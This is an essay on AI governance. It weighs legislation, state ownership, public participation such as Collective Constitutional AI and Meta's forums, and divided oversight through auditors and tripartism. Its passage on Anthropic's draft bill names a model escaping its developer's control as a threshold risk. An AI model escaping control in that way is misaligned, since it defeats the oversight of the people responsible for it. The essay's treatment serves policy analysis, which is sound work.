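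Legislation from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would have Congress itself permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. According to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026), it would also pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 computing operations until a federal review process was running, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violations. This is the most direct form of control by elected representatives, but it puts a technical threshold in a statute, where a mistake would be hard to correct.

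Lawmakers have shifted on whether federal law should override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have let the federal government block unsafe models but also overridden state AI laws. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would displace stronger state laws. The president may be a bigger obstacle to regulation. Wiblin notes that overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, and Democrats will hold 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. Unless Trump changes his mind or many Republicans join the Democrats, the president can prevent the other elected branch, Congress, from regulating AI.

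### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In a dispute in early 2026, Anthropic would not let the US Department of Defense use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. This reversed the usual argument, since the company insisted on limits and the government department objected. The department responded by designating Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". Gabriela Ramos writes in *Big Tech shouldn't be writing the rules for AI* that the department normally reserves this designation for foreign entities it considers threats to national security. Anthropic sued to challenge it.

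The company had accepted some military work. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026) says that US forces had already used the company's model in operations in Venezuela and Iran. The dispute was over two particular uses and who had the right to rule them out.

On one reading, a private firm was overruling an elected government. Voters elect the president who commands the armed forces and the Congress that funds them, but nobody outside Anthropic chose its executives. If a supplier can decide which lawful operations the military may carry out, it helps set defence policy without being accountable for it. The limits might also change with the company's interests. Just Security points out that Anthropic weakened a central safety pledge around the time many people were praising its stand. Citizens who liked the two limits could not vote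 on them or make the company keep them.

This reading is less convincing if the department could buy from another company. Refusing to sell is different from prohibiting a use, and companies may ordinarily turn down work they dislike. But only a few companies can build a frontier model, so if all of them refused the same use, the effect would be close to a veto.

On the other reading, the government punished a supplier for a lawful refusal. The department could have simply ended its business with Anthropic. Instead it applied a security label to an American company that, as far as the public could see, had only insisted on conditions. Just Security reports that some commentators saw political retaliation and a possible violation of constitutional rights. If the department had no reason beyond the company's terms to think the product insecure, it used a power over dangerous suppliers to punish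 disagreement; otherwise, the label was ordinary security regulation. A court can examine whether the department had another reason, which is why the case for government authority relies on courts as well as elections.

Ramos blames a failure of government more than either party. When a private company has to insist on basic ethical limits, she argues, the institutions that should protect the public have already failed. A statute on surveillance and autonomous weapons could have settled the matter for every supplier and administration. Without one, the choice was between an executive's conscience and an official's wishes, and it was made in a contract negotiation, which is a poor place to decide how a state may watch its citizens.

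The dispute also shows a danger in the new bills, since an official with the power to stop an unsafe model might use it against a company that had displeased the president. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise due process. Anthropic's draft bill would limit the official's power much more tightly and leave the final decision to a federal judge. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. A judge would offer companies real protection against retaliation, but such a high threshold would leave many dangerous releases to the company's discretion.

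### Regulating developers or owning them

Under all these proposals, private companies would go on building the models. Under state ownership, a government would build them itself or take over the companies that do. Officials can also control a company without owning it. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November, Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the board to take him back, and Lau and colleagues report that it did so within two weeks. Such pressure is harder to challenge than regulation because there may be no written order for a court to review.

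The main argument for public ownership is that private developers have a conflict of interest. A public laboratory would have no shareholders pressing for a release, so it could delay a model without losing a stock market listing. If one public project replaced several competitors, it could also slow down without an agreement that might break antitrust law. Elected officials could direct its work towards medicine or other public needs, and the profits would belong to the public. If frontier AI is as dangerous as some of its makers say, that may be another reason not to let private investors own it.

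A state that owned the developer would build the model, judge its safety and decide whether to stop it, which is the same concentration of powers that critics object to at OpenAI. The United States had a milder version of this problem with its Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress abolished the agency in 1974 and gave the safety work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A public AI laboratory would face a similar conflict, because ministers who had staked their reputations or military plans on a model would not be neutral judges of it. Secrecy could make this worse, because voters cannot punish ministers for decisions they never hear about.

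Government ownership would also remove a company that can refuse the government's demands. In the dispute over surveillance and weapons, the department had to argue with a supplier that had its own lawyers and could speak publicly. A civil servant running a state laboratory could resign or complain, but would find it much harder to withhold the model. Anyone who sees that dispute as government retaliation has a strong reason to prefer private developers governed by public law.

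A takeover would be difficult in practice too. Hatheway reports that companies own nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power and employ most of the researchers who can evaluate frontier systems. Ramos suggests that countries unable to build frontier models take the more modest step of public investment in smaller, open-source models suited to local languages and needs. She points to India, whose government built a national identity system and a payments network for everyday use. Public models could make a country less dependent on a few American companies, but those companies would still be training the most dangerous systems and would still need to be regulated.

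## The view that the people affected must take part in making the rules

Advocates of participation want the people who live with a rule to help write it. They start from a principle in Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, that people affected by a policy should have the right to discuss its contents and understand the reasons for it. Under either government regulation or public ownership, most citizens would take part in making rules for AI only by voting every few years for a government that also handles many other issues. People outside the developer's home country would have no vote.

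### Good results and the right to rule

According to the argument from consent, even a developer with excellent safeguards needs people's agreement before deciding what risks they run. Similarly, someone who invests a neighbour's savings without asking has taken control of another person's money, even if the investment does well. In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, Erman and Furendal describe two ways to obtain such agreement. Citizens can authorise a body directly, as when Europeans elect the European Parliament, or an authorised body can delegate power, as when EU governments appoint members of the European Commission. AI companies have neither kind of authorisation, so they represent only themselves when officials invite them to help draft regulations.

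Participation is not quite consent, however, because a citizen who loses a vote or is never invited to the meeting has not agreed to the result. Advocates therefore rely on the weaker claim that an equal chance to influence a rule is the closest large societies can come to consent.

Abiri reaches a similar conclusion by asking what people will accept. Social media companies let far more people publish and organise, yet the public came to doubt the companies' right to govern speech. He expects AI developers to face similar doubts even if their models behave perfectly. This prediction concerns legitimacy only in the sociological sense, meaning whether people accept an authority. Abiri also cites research by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that orderly legal forms made policies seem more legitimate to respondents in China, even when the policy was online censorship. A developer could likewise win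 acceptance with well-presented rules that nobody had authorised.

In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) proposes that citizens help draft a set of principles through hearings, assemblies and online consultations, and that developers be required to use it in training every frontier model that operates in the jurisdiction. To prevent participation that is only for show, Abiri wants three things from a system of AI rules. Institutions that people already recognise as speaking for them should adopt the rules, which gives the rules public authorship. The rules should come in familiar forms, such as plain-language rulebooks and records of what changed and why. People should also be able to ask an impartial reviewer to reconsider a decision, and the reviewer should have the power to correct it.

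Abiri's demand for reasons draws on the philosopher Seth Lazar, who argues that automated systems already shape what people may know, what they may have and what options are open to them. Lazar concludes that the people who design and deploy these systems owe the public enough explanation for a reasonable person to judge whether this power is legitimate. If Astra refuses to help a hospital's security team, the team needs to know which rule applied, what it is for, who made it and how to challenge it. An account of the model's internal calculations would be of little use to them. Abiri thinks published principles and short letters of reasons can provide the explanation people need, even when nobody can explain an individual output.

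Landemore and Tasioulas, in *We need to democratize AI*, apply a similar standard to OpenAI's first board, whose dismissal of Altman in 2023 was reversed within days. They argue that the board gave way so easily partly because it lacked legitimacy, which they define as the authority to issue binding orders. Four people had made a decision of great public importance and explained it only in the vaguest terms. Landemore and Tasioulas would make AI companies answer to citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, study a question and make recommendations or decisions. An assembly would have a better claim than four directors to speak for the public, but it would also need legal powers, because employees could still threaten to resign and investors could still threaten to withdraw their money.

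### The reply from competence

Critics reply that lay people cannot judge technical risk. A citizen chosen by lot, for example, would have little idea how to test Astra's hacking abilities. On Raz's account of authority, it may be reasonable to defer to people who know how.

A more ambitious version of the reply, similar to Hobbes's reasoning, is that keeping people safe itself helps make an authority legitimate. People cannot exercise their political rights if a catastrophe kills them or destroys the institutions they depend on. An authority that prevents the catastrophe therefore protects the conditions for self-government, even if nobody elected it.

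Erman and Furendal are suspicious of such claims, which they see as part of a narrative that AI is too complex, and politics too cumbersome, for elected officials to regulate it alone. Their suspicion is reasonable, but a claim that suits the companies may also be true. Bogiatzis-Gibbons gives a more useful answer in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, which is that citizens do not have to guide every technical decision. An assembly can work on a limited question under a legal mandate, with help from expert witnesses. The experts must disagree with one another, or they may in effect make the decision themselves. Finding such experts will be difficult in frontier AI, because so many specialists work for the companies whose decisions an assembly would examine.

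The argument from safety supports whoever actually keeps people safe, so a developer that relies on it must show that it does so, and its own confidence is weak evidence. The argument is also a stronger reason to hold back a dangerous model than to release one. A passer-by may pull a stranger out of the path of a car without asking, but needs permission to take the stranger on a dangerous journey that promises some benefit.

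### How much catastrophic risk to accept

In the autumn of 2026, Altman said, "The world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology." Austin (2026) replies in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody elected him to make that choice.

Suppose a new model would speed up drug research, but experts estimate a one in 10,000 chance that it would cause a cyberattack that shuts hospitals in several countries. Estimating that chance takes expertise, but an engineer can know how the model works without knowing how to weigh patients who need a new drug against patients who need a working hospital. The reply from competence therefore supports giving experts authority over the estimate, but not over whether the benefit justifies the risk.

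*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) argues that the moral case for a democratic process is stronger when a decision harms or benefits third parties, when those people cannot reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the expense of the process. One example it gives is the safety thresholds that a model must meet before release. A catastrophic cyberattack meets all three conditions, while a chatbot's choice of greeting meets none, and its users can decide that for themselves.

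In practice, estimating the risk is hard to separate from deciding whether the benefits justify it. Experts have no long record of similar accidents from which to calculate the odds, so their figure would depend heavily on judgement. Whoever presents the figure can also influence the answer, since "99.99 per cent safe" sounds more comforting than "one in 10,000". An assembly would need to hear the range of estimates and why the experts disagree. It could then set a limit in advance and leave specialists to test each model against it, so that citizens would not have to meet for every release. The specialists would still have considerable power over doubtful cases, so the rules would need to require them to report those cases publicly.

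A majority of citizens might also accept a high risk because they expect most of the benefits, while the danger falls mainly on a minority or on people abroad. The argument from consent cannot by itself justify such a decision, because the people in most danger did not agree to it. Supporters of participation therefore need to include rights that an assembly cannot vote away.

### Collective Constitutional AI

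In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran an early experiment to test what would happen if members of the public supplied the principles for training an AI model. They used Constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow a written list of principles called a constitution. Anthropic's staff had written the existing constitution.

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults to represent the population by age, gender, income and geography. They screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI because trials without this filter had produced poor data. Each participant voted on short statements about how an AI should behave and could add new ones after casting 30 votes. Together they cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense,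 offensive material and anything they judged irrelevant.

One statement they removed was "The AI should report illegal activity". Their technical reason was that the model had no means of reporting anything. But whether an AI should inform on its users is also a political question, and it matters more for agents that can send messages.

The researchers did not simply count votes. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar opinions, and the researchers estimated the probability that a random member of each group would agree with a statement. They then multiplied the two probabilities:

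GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

GAC stands for group-aware consensus. A statement with 90 per cent support in both groups scores 0.81. One with 95 per cent support in one group and 60 per cent in the other scores 0.57, although most people in each group support it. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the first statement would enter the constitution. The researchers chose this cut-off because they wanted the public constitution to contain as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's own, which had 95, so that training would be likely to work. They did not base it on a theory of how much agreement a rule needs.

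*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The multiplication reduces that problem, because a large group cannot outvote a smaller one that shows up as a separate bloc. It does much less for a minority scattered across both groups, such as people with a rare disability. It also leaves out the questions on which the groups disagree most, which are the ones where a society most needs a fair procedure.

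The two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and it more often described good behaviour instead of prohibiting bad behaviour. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. Both models scored about 72 per cent on a test of language understanding and 85 per cent on school mathematics. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. These results are good evidence that public principles need not make a model less capable. The evidence that the model followed those principles is weaker, because the researchers had no direct measure of adherence.

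Anthropic used small models for the experiment to save time and computing power. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic later used one clause to train a model it released. The company had made no commitment to adopt the rest. According to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*, a later version of the constitution was written with help from outside experts in law, psychology and philosophy, who can improve a document but do not represent the public.

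### Meta's forums and OpenAI's surveys

Meta asked broader groups about products it was already developing. In October 2023 it worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab on a Community Forum about AI chatbots. According to the lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024), 1,545 people took part in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The organisers recorded participants' opinions before and after they discussed the issues, a method called deliberative polling.

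About 60 per cent of the participants had used ChatGPT. Those who had not were generally more cautious and, for example, much less willing to let chatbots be offensive. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) found that the views of users and non-users generally moved closer together after the discussions. This suggests that people without experience of a technology will reconsider their views when they have time and information, though agreement doesn't prove better judgement. It is also little evidence of whether the same people could assess the risk of a cyberattack.

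Meta presented the forum as a source of advice. Broxmeyer (2024), a governance director at Meta, writes in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that the company published the results so that other companies, researchers and governments could use them. Another forum followed in October 2024, for which Meta lists 887 participants from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's 2025 analysis, they discussed how AI agents should interact with users and offer them "proactive, personalized experiences". That question assumes that Meta will build such agents, and it does not cover how dangerous a model would have to be before Meta held it back.

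OpenAI began in 2023 with a grant programme called Democratic Inputs to AI, which paid for research into democratic ways of governing AI systems but did not give the public any decisions to make. In 2025 the company surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries on how its models should behave. About a third lived in the United States, and every participant had to be able to read English. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) explains that each participant ranked four possible answers to between five and 20 prompts. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how it wants its models to behave.

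People agreed with the AI's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches people's views. OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement could have come from that training instead of the written rules.

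OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposals, which the company reviewed internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, and said it would be less likely to change the rules at the top of its hierarchy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not asked participants whether the proposals reflected what they meant, and that people had judged answers separately without weighing one principle against another. Deciding how much catastrophic risk to accept would consist almost entirely of such weighing.

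### How much power the public received

To judge such experiments, Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. A higher level means a company, or any other body that decides alone, has handed more of its power to a democratic process.

| Level | What the democratic process does |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing: the company decides alone |
| L1 | Advises the company, when the company chooses to ask |
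| L2 | Writes a rule that takes effect unless the company changes or vetoes it under a procedure set in advance |
| L3 | Makes a binding rule within an agreed area |
| L4 | Makes binding rules and starts automatically when a set condition arises |
| L5 | Also decides when and how to use further democratic processes |

Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's Community Forums at L1 and describe Collective Constitutional AI as arguably a move from L0 to L1. OpenAI's survey came later, but it fits the definition of L1 because the company's internal reviewers made the decisions. Only Meta's Oversight Board reaches L4, for its rulings on individual social media posts, but Meta did not design it to represent the public.

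Anthropic could have reached L2 fairly easily by publishing, before the vote, its grounds for accepting or rejecting a principle. To reach L3, it would have had to make a binding promise to adopt the result. A developer might sincerely make that promise about catastrophic risk and then break it when a competitor was about to release a better model, so someone outside the company would need legal power to enforce it. Participation at the higher levels therefore depends on courts and legislation, although Ovadya and colleagues hope that companies can test new democratic methods faster than governments would.

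A higher level is not always better, because a binding decision from a badly run assembly could do more harm than advice from a good one. Ovadya and colleagues also ask whether participants are representative, well informed and given time to deliberate, and whether the process can resist manipulation. L2 would be a sensible starting point for a limit on catastrophic risk, provided the company had to publish its reasons for any veto and could veto only on grounds it had set in advance.

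### Challenging a rule after it is made

Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that participation before a decision must be paired with contestation, the power to challenge the decision afterwards. A company can choose who attends a consultation and keep awkward subjects off the agenda. They cite interviews in which AI practitioners described narrow, rapid consultations that seldom let the public help decide what problem a product should solve. New uses also appear after release, and some of the people they affect would have had no reason to attend an earlier consultation.

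Effective challenges, in their view, require that people can organise, that power is divided among bodies able to check one another, and that critics can get information from independent sources. Existing appeal procedures mostly serve individuals. A programmer may be able to complain about one refusal, but a group of hospitals that thinks a whole category of models is unsafe has no obvious place to complain. Courts do not completely fill this gap, because claimants usually need a recognised legal claim, and in some countries they must show a concrete injury, which they cannot do for a catastrophe that has not yet happened.

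Cohen and Suzor use robodebt, an Australian government scheme that was found to be illegal, to show how several channels can work together. Complaints to the department, a social media campaign, press coverage and class actions exposed the scheme's errors, with help from an ombudsman, Senate committees and finally a Royal Commission. No single challenge had to succeed on its own. But this kind of pressure builds as harm accumulates, so it suits reversible decisions. If a model could cause a catastrophe on its first release, critics would need to challenge the safety threshold while the company was still testing it.

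Abiri would guarantee reviewers access to the records they need, publish deadlines for their decisions and let successful appeals change the rule as well as the individual result. These conditions require much more than letting people comment on a published document. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI*, for instance, criticises Claude's constitution and recommends that Anthropic cite the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights. Publishing the constitution made this criticism possible, but Anthropic remains free to ignore it.

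### Whom civil society groups speak for

Few citizens have the time to read a long safety report or bring a lawsuit, so campaign groups, unions and universities often do this for them. They can pool money and expertise, explain technical disclosures, and keep pressing their case after a consultation ends. Cohen and Suzor warn that companies pay more attention to groups connected with important sources of revenue. The EU expects civil society groups to represent the public interest when technical bodies write standards under its AI Act, but industry has long dominated those bodies and knows their procedures better.

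These groups also have a representation problem. Voters did not choose the organisations that asked the Senate for binding safety standards in September. A union's members may elect its leaders, but a campaign group's board may answer mainly to its donors. Bogiatzis-Gibbons adds that professional civil society groups tend to share qualifications, methods and career prospects with the experts they deal with, so people with different experience can be left out.

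Erman and Furendal distinguish between "democratic agents", who have authority to decide on behalf of others, and "agents of democracy", who strengthen values such as transparency and accountability without that authority. They count AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on automated decision-making, among the latter. A group can become a democratic agent if an authorised body delegates a task to it, as states did when they gave the International Committee of the Red Cross a role under the Geneva Conventions, but good intentions alone do not make it one. A company could also act as an agent of democracy if its commitment to transparency were sincere.

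How much a group's mandate matters depends on what the group wants to do. Anyone may publish evidence or ask a court to enforce the law. A billionaire's funding doesn't make the evidence worse, though readers should know who paid for it. But a group with a vote on how much catastrophic risk to accept would need to show who authorised it, how those people could replace it, and who funds it.

Cohen and Suzor think companies that want wider participation will probably have to cover the costs of people who could not otherwise afford to attend. But groups that rely on a developer's money may become reluctant to criticise that developer. A levy on developers, distributed by a body they do not control, would reduce that dependence while still helping people who could not afford to take part.

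### What surveys say about who should be in charge

Opinion polls reach people whom neither companies nor campaign groups have invited to take part. Austin reports a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI, and 63 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction to put safeguards in place. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

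Quinnipiac's question mentioned a drawback, which makes the high support more impressive, but "independent" could describe a government agency, a private auditor or a citizens' assembly. The question about a pause combined AI development with data centres, which some people oppose because they affect electricity prices or the local area. The figure for federal regulation is the clearest sign that a majority wants government involved. None of these results shows that people want to write the rules themselves, or would prefer an assembly to Congress.

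Polls also record opinions before people have had much chance to discuss them, and participants in Meta's forum changed some of their opinions after discussing them. A government could use a poll to learn that the public wants limits on AI companies, then ask an assembly what the limits should be.

### People outside the developers' home countries

Erman and Furendal hold that everyone AI affects should have a say, directly or through representatives, in the goals of AI governance. They accept that this seems unattainable worldwide, because citizens find it hard to follow or influence institutions so far from their daily lives. Bogiatzis-Gibbons adds that states are very unlikely to give non-citizens a vote, and that nobody can say precisely who is affected by a technology whose uses keep changing.

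Company consultations can cross borders more easily. Kenyans took part in OpenAI's survey and Nigerians in Meta's forum. This is an advantage, but the companies chose the participants and the questions, and OpenAI's English requirement excluded many of the people who already had the least influence over AI.

For models with users around the world, Abiri suggests a basic set of public rules with local additions, because he doubts that people everywhere would recognise a single global set. This could work well for political speech or medical advice, where countries may reasonably want different behaviour, but it cannot settle how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. If one country authorises a model that can attack hospital networks, patients in other countries are also in danger, whatever rules those countries have.

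The United Nations offers a partial answer. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI to assess the evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments and others can discuss it. The General Assembly appoints the panel's members, which gives them some indirect authorisation in Erman and Furendal's sense. But many governments in the Assembly were not freely elected, and neither the panel nor the dialogue can impose a safety threshold on a developer. The panel could give people in poorer countries estimates of risk that do not come from the companies, and their governments can raise objections in the dialogue.

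## The view that authority should be divided among several institutions

Advocates of divided authority want governments, auditors, industry and civil society to share the work of governing AI and check one another. Much of the theory comes from the political economist Elinor Ostrom. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes her study of farmers, fishers and herders who shared water, fish or pasture. Some had looked after these resources for centuries without dividing them into private property or handing them to a central government. In the larger systems, local groups enforced their own rules and joined wider associations to deal with problems that none could solve alone. Ostrom and her colleagues called such systems polycentric.

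Ostrom's cases show that people can keep order without a single ruler, but AI lacks two conditions that helped them. A village that adopts a bad fishing rule sees its catch fall and can try a different rule. The villagers also have a reason to correct their mistakes, because they suffer the consequences themselves. A frontier model could cause a catastrophe the first time its safeguards fail, and most of the victims might have had no part in making the rules.

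Julia Black's *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes* (2008) applied the idea to regulation. In the systems she describes, the state shares authority with private bodies or plays no part, and one organisation may both regulate and be regulated. The Forest Stewardship Council, for example, has no legal mandate, but some timber companies follow its rules because their customers trust it.

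Some people would instead divide power over AI by publishing the models, so that anyone can run and modify them. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accept that this weakens the largest developers' control, but warn that users can remove a published model's safeguards and that nobody can recall it. They suggest auditor access and democratic oversight as safer ways to get some of the same benefits. Under divided oversight, a few companies would still hold the models, but other institutions would have power over what the companies did with them.

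Supporters argue that dividing authority among several institutions limits the damage that one captured or mistaken body can do, stops AI developers from judging their own work, brings in knowledge that no single institution has, and draws on several kinds of legitimacy.

### Protection against capture and error

An overseer is captured when it serves the interests of those it oversees. If one regulator decides alone, a company has to win over only that regulator, and nobody corrects the regulator's honest mistakes.

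Several reviewers could catch dangerous models that a single reviewer would miss, especially if their errors are unrelated. Suppose each of three reviewers misses one dangerous model in five, and any of them can block a release. If their errors are unrelated, all three will miss the same model once in 125 cases (0.2³ = 0.008). If they all rely on the same test from the developer, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the figure could be close to one in five.

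Extra reviewers also raise more false alarms. If each would wrongly block one safe model in ten, the three together would block about 27 per cent of safe models (1 − 0.9³ = 0.271), some of which might have helped patients. Requiring all three to agree before stopping a release would avoid most false alarms, but would stop only about half the dangerous models (0.8³ = 0.512). The benefit of dividing authority therefore depends on whether the reviewers gather their own evidence and on what happens when only one of them objects.

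The White House accord does badly on independence, because the same commercial pressure could weaken all four of its company-run layers at once.

Many proposals for divided oversight have a different weakness, because they give each institution a separate job. Suppose one body writes the standard, another tests the model and a third punishes violations. A company that captures the first body also undermines the other two, because even an honest auditor may then certify that a model meets a worthless standard. Protection against capture requires some overlap, so that a second institution can do the job when the first fails.

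### Giving public-interest groups a formal role

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite explain why good regulators are so easy to capture. They use an example from the political scientist John Scholz, in which a company must reduce its sulphur pollution. The table gives the sulphur removed and the cost to the company each year.

| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator enforces every rule |
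|---|---|---|
| Company makes an honest effort | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Company evades the rules | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

Evading saves the company $1 million and strict enforcement removes another 25 tons, regardless of what the other side does. But if both act on these incentives, they end up removing 75 tons at a cost of $3 million, when cooperation would have removed 100 tons for $2 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which the two sides can escape if they expect to keep dealing with each other, because each can punish the other's bad behaviour later.

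A long relationship also makes corruption easier, because it gives a company time to find out whether an official will accept favours and gives the official hope of receiving more. Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky studied 96 Australian regulatory agencies and found that agencies prosecuted less when they oversaw few companies in a single industry, when the same inspectors kept returning to the same companies, and when many inspectors had worked in the industry. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that healthy cooperation and capture would both produce this pattern.

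Frontier AI closely fits the conditions for regulatory capture. It is a single industry with few developers, and they employ many of the specialists a regulator would want to hire. Embedded evaluators would see the same colleagues every day. Rotating them would make capture less likely, but they would lose some of the familiarity that makes them useful.

Ayres and Braithwaite propose a system called tripartism to keep the cooperation while reducing the danger. A public-interest group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with the company, and have the same right to sue or prosecute. The group could punish a company that a friendly regulator had let off, and embarrass the regulator for doing so. For example, a hospital association might examine the tests behind Astra's release, question OpenAI and the regulator before they reached an agreement, and go to court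 if the agreement broke the law.

The group could be captured too. Ayres and Braithwaite rely on rivals ready to take the group's place, because they do not want to add a guardian for every guardian. Their earlier article *Tripartism* (1991) gives an example. In the early 1980s the Australian Federation of Consumer Organizations had the resources to sit on only about 50 committees that wrote product standards. It sometimes turned down a seat but asked for the drafts and minutes, which warned the committee that the federation might join later.

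This threat works only if outsiders can find out what is going on. Ayres and Braithwaite would therefore open the regulator's information to all of a group's members, but if a full report on a frontier model were shared that widely, thousands of people might learn how to attack a hospital network. It would be safer to give access only to a few representatives with security clearances, but ordinary members would then find it much harder to tell whether a representative had become too friendly with the company.

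*Self‐interest and responsive regulation* raises another objection, arguing that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate the many subtle ways in which interest groups influence regulation. Ayres and Braithwaite do expect groups to have their own interests. They count trade unions as suitable third parties in workplace safety, and even suggest that car rental firms might be good at enforcing a law on car quality. A cloud company might similarly be a well-informed critic of an AI developer, but it might also use its role in regulation to delay a competitor.

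Ayres and Braithwaite described their argument as purely theoretical and asked others to find out where it holds. They designed tripartism for enforcing laws that a legislature has already passed, and thought that making new rules would need wider participation. Their theory therefore supports, at most, giving a hospital association the power to enforce a limit on catastrophic risk, but not the power to set that limit.

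### Separating the builder from the judge

A developer under pressure to launch may ask its safety staff to review less or approve a model too soon. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe this as a structural conflict of interest. They cite the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

This is a strong argument for an outside judge, but it requires only one. A government agency that tested and licensed every model would satisfy it, so anyone who also wants private auditors needs another reason.

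Brundage and colleagues give two reasons for giving the main auditing job to private bodies. Most governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts, and they adapt slowly when the technology changes. Private auditing also prevents any one institution, including the government, from gaining too much power over AI oversight. If only officials could examine models, nobody else would have the evidence to disagree when an administration called a model unsafe in order to punish a company like Anthropic. An auditor with the same access could contradict the officials, both in that case and if the government played down the danger of a risky model it wanted for its own purposes.

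Brundage and colleagues would still have governments set minimum requirements for auditors, accredit or supervise them, and punish negligent work. This gives governments back some of the power that private auditing was meant to keep from them, since an official who can end an auditor's career may be able to influence the auditor's findings without dictating them. Brundage and colleagues suggest placing a non-profit "auditor of auditors" between the government and the auditors, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, while the government would have final approval of its standards. This would make political interference more visible, though a determined government could probably still interfere.

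Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that test models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would have more work if governments adopted the plan. Their interest is a reason to ask for evidence that auditors can stay independent of the companies they examine, though it does not refute the argument about concentrated power.

### What each institution knows

Each institution also knows things that the others do not. A developer knows how it trained a model and which problems its staff noticed. An auditor that works with several developers can compare their safeguards and notice a weakness they share. Intelligence agencies may know which hostile groups are trying to obtain a model. A nurse may be the first to see that a hospital's new system fails in an emergency.

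By itself, the argument from knowledge supports listening to many people. A regulator can take evidence from nurses without giving them power over its decision. But Black suggests that regulators are less likely to respond to a group when they do not depend on it, when it cannot put pressure on them, and when its demands would limit their freedom. A right to see documents or go to court helps such a group get an answer. The argument therefore supports legal rights for outsiders, though rarely a veto.

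### How institutions would divide the work

Once elected representatives or a citizens' assembly have set a limit on catastrophic risk, specialists must turn it into tests. They need developers' help to learn what is technically possible. But if developers dominate the drafting, they can choose a standard they already meet.

Testing begins inside the company, which can examine a model throughout its training. Auditors can then check the company's claims against confidential records, and government testers can use secret information about weapons or hostile states. According to Brundage and colleagues, British and American government institutes have found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Those cases show that outside testing is useful, but not whether private auditors would do equally well.

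Publishing audits is harder, because a full report could expose trade secrets or help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues propose letting executives, directors and sometimes regulators read the full report, and giving the public a summary or an edited version. Journalists and campaigners could question the public version, but they would have to trust the auditor's judgement about what to leave out. This is one reason to let a second institution see the original.

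Regulators and courts can punish a company with fines, damages or restrictions, and private bodies can add to the pressure. An insurer might charge more to cover a business that uses an unaudited model, and a bank might refuse to buy such a model. A public-interest group with a right to sue could bring a case that officials preferred to avoid. Private pressure is weakest against a developer so far ahead of its rivals that customers have few alternatives.

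Stopping a model in an emergency is the task least suited to being divided, because several institutions may take too long to agree. The developer can act fastest, and a regulator needs the legal power to make it stop the model. An auditor who discovers a serious danger should be able to report it to that regulator without the company's permission. Other institutions can do more after the regulator has ordered a stop. A court can then decide whether the regulator was right, and outside experts can examine the evidence.

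Elected legislatures, or assemblies they have authorised, are mainly responsible for representing the public. Auditors and most campaigners have no mandate to do so, though campaigners can point out people whom legislators have overlooked. In *A Multilevel Framework for AI Governance*, Choung, David and Seberger (2023) consider it unrealistic, and even unfair, to expect individual citizens, many of whom know little about AI's risks, to control a new technology without help from governments and companies.

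| Institution | Main functions | What it contributes | What it cannot supply | Characteristic weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
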